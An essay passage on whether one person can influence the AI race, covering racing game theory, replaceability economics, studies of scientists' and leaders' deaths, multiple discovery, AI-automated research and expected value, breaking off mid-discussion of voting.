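# Can one person influence the outcome of an AI race, and what does that person owe?

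## What is the AI race, and which of its outcomes could a person influence?

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to reach more capable artificial intelligence first. Slowing down alone puts a competitor at a disadvantage, and many of the people running the race also believe that what they are building could be catastrophic. Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research into making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, one of the leading companies. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

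A researcher, official or voter who takes such figures seriously may ask how much one person can change, and what that person owes if they can change a little or nothing. Both answers depend on how the race works.

### The competitors

Frontier labs are companies that build AI models at or near the most capable level. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also building models. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain model families, as do dozens of other companies, including Meituan, a food-delivery company.

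Chinese developers trail American ones by different amounts on different tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run) at its release, but still behind the best American models.

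That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a comparison of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi had scored 32.2% in a British and American study, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at around 3%. In late November, Ahmed (2026) described a Chinese lag of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. At most, these figures support an American lead of some months, wide in some skills and close to nothing in others, and it is easy to imagine America losing a lead that short.

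American officials say openly that they fear losing the AI race. According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the United States cannot stop because China would carry on, and that if China took the lead in AI "nothing else matters". The labs also fear one another. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic, described a race between that company and OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 that no lab could slow down by itself. Anthropic has dropped an earlier pledge to halt.

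China's position is less clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, though the chief executive of Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards it. If American officials fear what China would do with a decisive lead, Chinese officials have the same reason to fear an American one. Chinese developers also compete with each other as fiercely as with foreign ones, so a Chinese lab that slowed down alone would probably lose its place to a domestic rival before a foreign one.

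### Two games

Game theorists describe such a situation by listing what each side gets from each combination of choices. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists these payoffs as advocates of racing see them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

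| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A races** | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table overstates the payoffs of racing. They cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it brings risks of war and loss of control. They also cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centers, so the first to build AGI may fail to dominate anyone. Against a rival who slows, racing and slowing then both have a payoff of 3. If the payoff for racing alone were cut again, to 2, the result would be an assurance game, though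 they do not take this step.

| Assurance game | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| **A races** | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Now A does best by slowing if B slows and by racing if B races, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the chance that B slows. Slowing is worth 3*p* to A on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so slowing is better when *p* is more than one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing is again worth 3*p*, but racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. That is larger for every possible *p*, so A does better by racing however much it trusts B to slow.

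The players in these tables are labs or states, so only a chief executive or a head of government comes close to being one. Everyone else has to influence a player from inside or outside, and what helps depends on the game. In an assurance game, information can be enough. An inspector who shows each side that the other has really slowed, or a diplomat whom both sides believe, could raise *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 and so change what both sides want to do. In a prisoner's dilemma the same inspector changes nothing, because a government still prefers to race even when it is certain its rival will slow. The payoffs have to change, through treaties, sanctions or evidence that racing is more dangerous than governments think. With the numbers above, a penalty of between 1 and 2 points on racing turns the dilemma into an assurance game, and a penalty above 2 makes slowing the better choice whatever the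 rival does.

Nobody has measured the real payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both states, so it was unlikely to favor restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) include such a term in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They give racing a 15% chance of catastrophe and vary how bad the states think the catastrophe would be. When states rate it as mild, racing is the only stable outcome. As the rating rises, an assurance game appears, which they call "Trust", and when the rating is high enough, both states pause without needing to trust each other. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard sees an opportunity and keeps racing. Racing prevails most easily when the two states have nearly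 equal capabilities, so the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models is worrying.

The result depends mainly on the cost that governments perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that this perception is shifting towards caution. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which show what scientists and citizens think. Bessent's remark is better evidence of how one of the two governments reasons now.

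### Racing to the precipice

The tables allow only two choices, but real developers choose how much care to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work on this choice builds on.

A number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team's capability *c* is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The enmity *e* is 1 when a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

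Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose complete safety once *μ* is at least *en*. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more hatred and rises with *μ*, because when *μ* is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

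Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
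| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because it helps teams judge when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in contention. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it still limits its precautions to stay ahead, setting its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. But more teams and more knowledge don't always raise the risk. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal (*μ* = 10, *e* = 1), going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, since only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

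In the model's public case, a person can make disaster more likely by joining the team in second place, even if that team loses and never builds anything. Suppose two teams are hostile (*e* = 1) and the leader is 0.4 ahead. The leader builds at a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If an engineer joins the runner-up and narrows the gap to 0.3, the leader's safety level drops to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. A person on the leading team who widens the lead makes disaster less likely.

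These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Teams in the model choose once, cannot bargain, and never regard a disaster as worse than a hated rival's victory. Later work complicates the result on information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a moderate pace. The two findings are compatible, because a team choosing its precautions alone is tempted to cut them when it knows a rival's strength, while firms trying to restrain each other need to see what the other is doing. Someone deciding whether to publish a lab's progress would have to know which situation the lab is in.

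### An experiment with 340 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each player ran a company that raced against one other player's, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more in the round itself. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

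At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for their group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time on average when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Players facing 90% were no more careful than players facing 60%, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. A separate test of each player's appetite for risk did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

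The opponent's previous move did predict a player's choice. In one of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, though in the model specified in advance the effect was smaller and just missed statistical significance. The finding in the paper's title is less certain. Being ahead was associated with safer play only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and this result was significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113). Both findings come from analyses devised after the planned ones had failed, and neither shows that one thing caused the other.

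The setup also differs from the real race in a morally important way, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. Still, more than half of all choices were Unsafe even among players who could face a 90% chance of losing everything. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that competitors will slow down once they understand the danger. The link between players' choices and their opponent's last move gives some support to the more modest hope that visible restraint by one competitor makes restraint by the other more likely.

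### What a person might change

"Influencing the race" can mean at least four things: changing when powerful AI arrives, who has it, how safely they build it, or how well prepared everyone else is.

Timing looks like the hardest outcome for one person to influence. Gul points out that China would stay at the frontier even if one or two Chinese companies failed badly. One engineer's absence from an American lab would likewise make little difference. Individuals have somewhat more influence over who ends up with the technology, partly because it can be stolen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing their models, so a good security engineer may affect who owns advanced AI more than a good model-builder does. How safely a lab builds AI depends on decisions inside a handful of organizations, where only a few people have real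 authority.

Preparedness is different because people can improve it piece by piece. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that AI development may need pacing to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities. A hospital administrator can do some of that hardening without working at an AI lab. Securing one hospital's computers protects its patients even if no other hospital does the same.

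The outcomes also affect one another. In the Armstrong model, every gain in safety reduces speed, so a more careful lab may lose the lead to a less careful one. Faster progress gives safety researchers more advanced systems to study, but if development runs twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation.

People also disagree about which outcomes are good. Some want delay. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Others, including Altman and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, have argued that democracies must get there before authoritarian states do. Some want the benefits sooner, because delayed cures and economic growth will come too late for some people. And some doubt the danger. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%,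 depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so around half or more gave a lower chance. An engineer who brings an American lab's next model forward by a month has therefore done good according to some of these views and harm according to others.

### Four moral terms

An obligation is something it would be wrong not to do. A babysitter, for example, has to stay until the parents come home. A permission leaves the choice open, so someone with a free Saturday may garden or read without wronging anyone. Supererogation is good action beyond duty, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Donating is admirable, but people who don't donate do nothing wrong.

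Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a cyclist falls on an empty road and the only passer-by phones for an ambulance, which arrives an hour sooner than it would have without the call. That hour is the caller's counterfactual impact. On a busy street where three people have already phoned, an equally kind person who makes the same call has no counterfactual impact.

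The term describes an effect and doesn't imply praise or blame. It is hard to apply to the race because "otherwise" includes whatever colleagues, replacements and rivals would have done. An engineer who turns down a job at a frontier lab may never learn who took it instead.

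## If one person refuses the work, does someone else simply do it?

When an engineer turns down a job at a frontier lab, the recruiter usually calls the next candidate. If that candidate accepts and does the work equally well, the refusal does not affect the race. Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not, and it may be far from complete even at a famous company with thousands of applicants.

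MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, gives a simple version of the argument. Sophie, a graduate, could work for a charity in a poor country and save ten lives a week. Such jobs attract many applicants, so without her the charity would hire someone slightly less effective, who would save nine. Sophie's contribution is therefore one life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie refuses an engineering job at a petrochemical company, another engineer will take it and the company will emit just as much carbon. If she accepts, she makes nobody worse off and can give away most of her salary. MacAskill's real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them less efficient than another manager would have, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

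MacAskill had donors in mind, but a capabilities researcher who gives money to safety work could reason in the same way. The reasoning depends on the factual premise that somebody nearly as good would step in. MacAskill concedes in a footnote that replacement can be "considerably more complex" and sets the complications aside because they don't affect the philosophical point, though they do affect how much a refusal changes.

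80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) is an apology from the careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, which had sometimes presented the idea too simply. An employer may find nobody else at the same salary. The first choice for a job is often much better than the second. And whoever would have taken the job is now free to do something else. If a person's true impact is half of what it appears to be, then half of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm. (Whether taking part can be wrong even when it changes nothing is a separate moral question.)

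### How many jobs disappear

Labor economics can answer the narrower question of how many fewer people end up working in an occupation when one person withdraws from it. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* works through the case of someone entering an occupation, and withdrawal is the same calculation in reverse.

The answer depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1%. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which the number of jobs falls when pay rises by 1%, written here as a positive number. When one worker withdraws,

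jobs lost = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Suppose 10,000 people work as AI researchers at $200,000 a year, and the elasticities of labor supply and demand are both 1. If one researcher quits the field, employers are a worker short and bid up pay. A 1% raise would attract 100 new researchers and lead employers to cut 100 jobs, closing a gap of 200. To close a gap of one, pay has to rise by a two-hundredth of 1%, or $10 a year. That raise attracts the equivalent of half a new researcher and eliminates the equivalent of half a job.

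| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Jobs lost per withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If 1,000 withdrawals would remove 500 jobs, each removes half a job on average. Most withdrawals change no employer's plans, because a $10 change in salaries is usually too small to matter, but an occasional one leads a company to cancel jobs.

A person who refuses a job is fully replaced in two situations. The first is when the number of places is fixed, which makes the demand elasticity zero. Britain trains a more or less fixed number of barristers and doctors each year, so an applicant who drops out gives up a place to someone else. The second is when an unlimited number of equally able people would take the job at the going wage. At the opposite extreme, some employers hire everyone who meets a high standard and would hire more if they could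 find them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has openly struggled to find suitable staff. Someone who turns down such an employer leaves it with nearly one fewer worker.

At frontier labs, the answer probably depends on the job. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) infers from high salaries and fast hiring that a shortage of talent holds these companies back, and rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. That seems right for the few people who can design a large training run. It is less convincing for a marketing job with hundreds of qualified applicants. The argument may also fail for some researchers, because a lab with limited computing power may have a fixed number of places for people to run experiments.

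Nobody has measured these elasticities for frontier researchers, and economists rarely have good estimates even for large occupations, so one half is only a reasonable starting guess. Because researchers take years to train, their supply is much less elastic over the next twelve months than over the next twenty years. People who expect the decisive work to happen soon therefore have more reason to think they are hard to replace than people who expect it in the 2040s.

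### Who the replacement is

Counting jobs treats all workers as equally productive. Suppose a researcher produces 10 units of work a year and the likely replacement would produce 9. If the job is certain to be filled, a refusal reduces the lab's output by 1 unit, as in Sophie's case. If there is an even chance that the job stays empty, the average loss is half of 10 plus half of 1, or 5.5 units. That is probably too high, because a lab one person short will usually move people around and leave its least valuable post empty. If that post produces 4 units, the average loss is 1 plus half of 4, or 3 units, which is still three times the loss that the simple argument implies.

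A job offer is also some evidence about the size of the quality gap between the person chosen and the runner-up. Hiring is imperfect, but 80,000 Hours points out that the person a lab chooses is probably better at the work, which is a bad thing if the work is harmful.

Two candidates can differ in more than skill. A reply to the forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?*, which urges lab employees to quit, argues that a replacement would be almost as good at capabilities work but would care far less about the danger. If that is true, quitting slows the lab slightly and makes it less careful. But people who make this argument rarely know who would replace them, and it is flattering to believe that they care more than a replacement would.

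A replacement also leaves a gap elsewhere, which someone else may fill, leaving another gap. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the "Iteration Effect", and the simple analysis misses it by comparing a person with only one replacement. Imagine that an engineer refuses a job at a frontier lab to slow down AI. The lab hires someone from a rival lab, the rival hires a programmer from a bank's fraud team, and the bank finds nobody. Both labs are fully staffed, and the main effect of the refusal is that more of the bank's customers lose money to fraud. If the lab had instead hired a safety researcher from a university, the refusal would have reduced the amount of safety research being done.

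A person who refuses the work also has an impact through what they do instead. If an engineer turns down a job at an AI lab and secures hospital computers, the impact of that work may well be easier to predict than the effect of the refusal on the lab.

### When a whole lab stops

Companies can be replaceable too. Suppose the leading lab reaches every milestone seven months before its nearest follower. If the leader shuts down and the follower carries on at its own pace, the world reaches the next milestone seven months later than it otherwise would. A leader that stops alone can therefore delay the frontier by at most its lead, if the follower doesn't depend on the leader.

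If every American lab stopped and no Chinese lab did, the delay would be roughly as long as America's lead over China, which is about seven to nine months on several estimates. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a shorter estimate from Mozilla. Other analysts measure the gap in performance, which is hard to convert into time. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

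If a single American lab stopped, the delay would be shorter than any of these figures suggests, because the lab's nearest followers are also American. If Anthropic closed, for example, OpenAI and Google would probably hire its researchers and rent its chips, which would speed them up and shorten the delay.

A rough calculation shows that any one employee accounts for very little of a lab's lead. A generous assumption is that a lab with 1,000 researchers has a seven-month lead. Seven months is about 5,000 hours, so an equal share is five hours. If a replacement makes up half of the lost work, one refusal delays the frontier by two and a half hours. The true figure for the first person to leave is probably lower, since a lab that loses one researcher out of 1,000 drops its least promising project first. A delay of a few hours for the whole world may matter, but it is much less than most people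 have in mind when they ask whether they should quit.

This changes if the followers are copying the leader. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Ahmed lists a crackdown on it, along with American export controls on chips, among the pressures now facing Chinese labs. Suppose a follower is seven months behind, keeps pace only by copying, and would work at half speed on its own. The leader is 12 months from the next milestone. If the leader stops today, the follower needs seven months to catch up with what already exists and then 24 months to reach the milestone alone. It arrives after 31 months instead of the leader's 12, so the delay is 19 months, nearly three times the lead, and it grows with each further milestone.

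The effect of stopping depends heavily on how much of the followers' progress is their own, and the evidence on that is mixed. Chinese labs have produced efficient methods that don't obviously come from copying, and some of their models have led in particular skills, where they had nobody to copy. But a crackdown on distillation threatens these labs, which suggests that it matters to their progress. A person who wants to slow the frontier might do more by preventing others from copying a leading model than by refusing to help build it.

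### What happens when a star scientist dies

Arguments about replacement usually fail because nobody can observe what would have happened if a person had not done the work. Economists get around this by studying unexpected deaths. Such a death changes nothing else about the person's field, so researchers can compare what happens next with what happens in similar fields where nobody died.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, began with 10,349 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. They identified 112 who had died suddenly while still active, at an average age of 57, and followed their coauthors. This gave them 5,267 pairs of elite scientist and coauthor. They matched these coauthors with similar coauthors of elite scientists who had not died.

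After a star's death, the collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The average star had 47 coauthors in the data, so their combined loss was about equal to the whole output of two to four of them, on top of the star's own lost work. The drop was not significantly larger for collaborators who had worked with the star closely or recently, as it would have been if the problem were losing the star's help with the work. It was also not significantly larger for those whose star had good connections at the main funding agency. It was steeper for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's, and Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the collaborators had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

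*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019), a later study, looked at whole fields. It examined 452 star scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after long illnesses. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been working with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars were still alive.

Former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more, and within five years this increase fully offset the collaborators' decline. A smaller percentage rise was enough because these outsiders had already been writing about 89% of the papers. Many of the newcomers came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, and their additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little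 sign that the stars had used money or editorial power to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist in that scientist's own subfield.

This apparently strong evidence for replaceability has three limits. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so they measure only how everyone else responded, not whether the field recovered everything it lost. The recovery also took years, which may be acceptable in cell biology but is a long time in a race where the leader is months ahead. Finally, the replacements did different work, so a person's death or departure may greatly change what a field produces even if it has little effect on how much.

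Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields such as particle physics, where the need for expensive equipment concentrates work in a few enormous teams. Frontier AI looks much more like particle physics than like small medical laboratories. An outsider whose idea needs a billion-dollar data center cannot enter the field by applying for a grant. Resignation also differs from death, because a researcher who leaves one lab can take the same knowledge to another.

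### What happens when a national leader dies

Very few people run a frontier lab or a government. When one of them leaves, the vacancy is filled within days, which might suggest that these leaders are highly replaceable too. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested this for heads of government.

Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries after the Second World War. Comparing growth under different leaders would prove little, because voters often throw leaders out during recessions, and coups are less likely when growth is high. They therefore used only leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They excluded assassinations, which may result from trouble in the country. That left 57 deaths with usable economic data. For each, they compared average growth in the years before and after the death, and checked whether the change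 was larger than the usual variation in that country's growth.

Jones and Olken found that a national leader one standard deviation better than another (roughly the difference between an average leader and one in the top sixth) raised annual economic growth by about 1.5 percentage points. Over ten years, that makes an economy about 16% larger. The effect came from autocracies and was larger where the ruler faced no parties or legislature. They found no effect on growth in democracies.

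Each of these leaders had a successor with the same powers, but the outcome changed because the successor used them differently. So the fact that someone can be replaced doesn't prove that they didn't matter. The method can detect only differences between one leader and the next, so if a system always selects the same type of person, its leaders will look unimportant even if that type of person has a large influence.

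It is much harder to tell which leaders made the difference. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to growth and found that few of their effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. Similarly, a lab's board can be confident that its choice of chief executive matters and still have little idea which candidate would be better for the world.

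The gap between autocracies and democracies seems to me the most useful part of the result for the AI race, though companies differ from countries and nobody has repeated the study with labs. It suggests looking at what a person is free to decide. A chief executive who can override the board on whether to release a model is probably much less replaceable than one with the same title and talents who can't.

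### Would someone else have discovered it anyway?

Technological determinism is the view that existing knowledge and economic or military demand set the path of technology, regardless of who takes part. Its best evidence is that scientists keep making the same discoveries independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the historical record contains thousands of such cases, which he called multiples. Two other sociologists had already listed about 150 of them in 1922. On this view, a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough people are working on the problem. Merton noted that scholars had been reaching this idea independently for centuries.

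Merton had gone further in a 1961 paper. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes its hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so the discoveries made only once need a special explanation. For example, many of the physicist Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on a far larger scale, using more than 40 million journal articles. They measured how far each paper displaced the older work it cited most, with a high score if later authors cited the new paper and stopped citing its predecessor. When several high-scoring papers displaced the same predecessor, Li and colleagues counted these papers as a multiple discovery. Among 12,564 influential papers of this kind, they found that breakthroughs typically came in groups. In 1936 Alonzo Church and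 Alan Turing separately recast Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of mathematics, and in 1953 Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling made their own case for the double helix, as did James Watson and Francis Crick. On this view, without Turing or Watson, science would have used a different framework and still advanced.

The index probably overstates the case, since two papers can replace the same predecessor without containing the same discovery. Merton saw a more serious problem, which is that historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. He wrote that if the number of people trying falls far enough, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time.

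The effect of one refusal depends on how many others are working on the same problem. Suppose each team has a 20% chance of solving a problem this year, independently of the others. If one of ten teams quits, the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 89% to 87%. If one of two teams quits, it falls from 36% to 20%. An engineer who refuses to work on the most popular way of making models more capable therefore probably does little to slow that work, while someone who abandons a safety problem that only two groups in the world are studying may delay its solution by years.

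Merton also answered the objection that some people are geniuses. He argued that others would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a group of lesser scientists. Studies of star scientists fit this theory rather well. When a star dies, many people move into the field over several years and take it in another direction.

Determinism is therefore much more convincing about whether a technology arrives than about when it arrives or in what form. Li and colleagues themselves say that funding and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen. For most of the history of science, this qualification is minor. It hardly matters now, for example, whether computer science grew out of Turing's machines or Church's calculus. With AI it could matter a great deal, because even if some form of superintelligence is inevitable, one that people can control is a different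 outcome from one that they can't. The studies of national leaders also count against the strongest form of determinism, which Jones and Olken trace to Tolstoy and which treats individuals as just labels for underlying social forces.

### When AI does the research

Everything so far assumes that the replacement is a person, but at Anthropic it is increasingly an AI model. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's figure for how much of its code its AI model writes, and The Decoder has since put the share at over 90%. Code is only part of research, but Anthropic also uses its most capable models extensively in the rest of it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article on the company's August risk report.

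For now, AI may have increased the leverage of many Anthropic researchers. According to Benzinga, the company said in the same report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. Coding was evidently not the only bottleneck. Suppose a project used to take a researcher 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of deciding what to try. If AI cuts the coding to 10 hours, the researcher can finish five projects in the 300 hours that three used to take. If that researcher leaves and nobody can take over the deciding, the lab loses five projects in that time instead of three.

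The gain goes mainly to people with expertise and judgment. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. People typically decided most of what to do, and Claude decided most of how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. A junior programmer who carries out someone else's plan is in a much weaker position, because the lab can replace that work by buying more computing time.

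This advantage will last only as long as people are better than AI at choosing what to do. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The two matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. If that trend continues, a lab that loses a researcher could run another copy of the model instead. In the labor market formula, copies of a model act like a very elastic supply of workers, so the share of a job that disappears when someone refuses falls towards zero.

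A copy that replaces one researcher would still use chips that could have been doing something else. Anthropic's most extreme scenario, as The Decoder describes it, is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors and only computing power limits the pace of progress. Influence would then shift to the people who control the chips, including executives who decide which projects get computing time and officials who write export rules. The people who train and test the models that do the research would also have influence, since a flaw in one model would affect the work of every copy. A security engineer who prevents the theft of such a model would be protecting something close to an entire research staff.

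Automation could also make chief executives more powerful within their own companies. Jones and Olken found that individual leaders mattered most where they faced the fewest institutional constraints, and one constraint on the head of a lab today is that staff can refuse to do the work. A chief executive who needs 1,000 researchers has to keep most of them willing and take a threat of mass resignation seriously, while one who needs 20 researchers and a large data center has much less to fear from refusals or resignations. Researchers who refuse, alone or together, therefore probably have more influence now than they will in a few years.

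## Is a very small chance of changing the outcome a reason to act?

An engineer whose refusal would delay the frontier by a few hours might decide that the effect is too small to matter. Many people who worry about AI would disagree, because even a tiny change in the odds may be worth a lot when billions of lives depend on the result. Their reasoning uses expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, all added together. The argument has three premises:

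1. The stakes are vast, because a catastrophe could kill eight billion people.
2. One person can do something that makes the catastrophe slightly less likely.
3. An action is worth doing if its expected value is greater than its cost.

Suppose someone can lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion. A billionth of eight billion lives is eight lives, so the action seems worth doing even at a large personal cost. (Whether morality can demand that cost is another question.)

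Some versions of the argument also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes the stakes far larger but much harder to estimate. One reason, discussed in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, is that the value of surviving one danger depends on the dangers that come later. If humanity survives AI and then faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, it can expect to last about four more centuries, compared with about 99 if the later risk is 1%. But the argument doesn't need future generations, because the eight billion people alive today are enough to make the stakes high. Its other two premises are easier to attack.

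### One vote in an election

Elections are a good test of the second premise, because analysts can use polls and past results to estimate how often one vote matters. Parfit's letter to a philosophy journal, *Correspondence* (1981), starts from an estimate that one vote had a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. If the better candidate's victory would benefit the 200 million Americans of the time by an average of $50 each, the total benefit is $10 billion, and a 1 in 100 million chance of it is worth $100. With these odds and this population, one vote is worth twice the average benefit per person, so voting is worthwhile for anyone who cares equally about everybody, as long as the average benefit is more than half of what it costs that person to vote.

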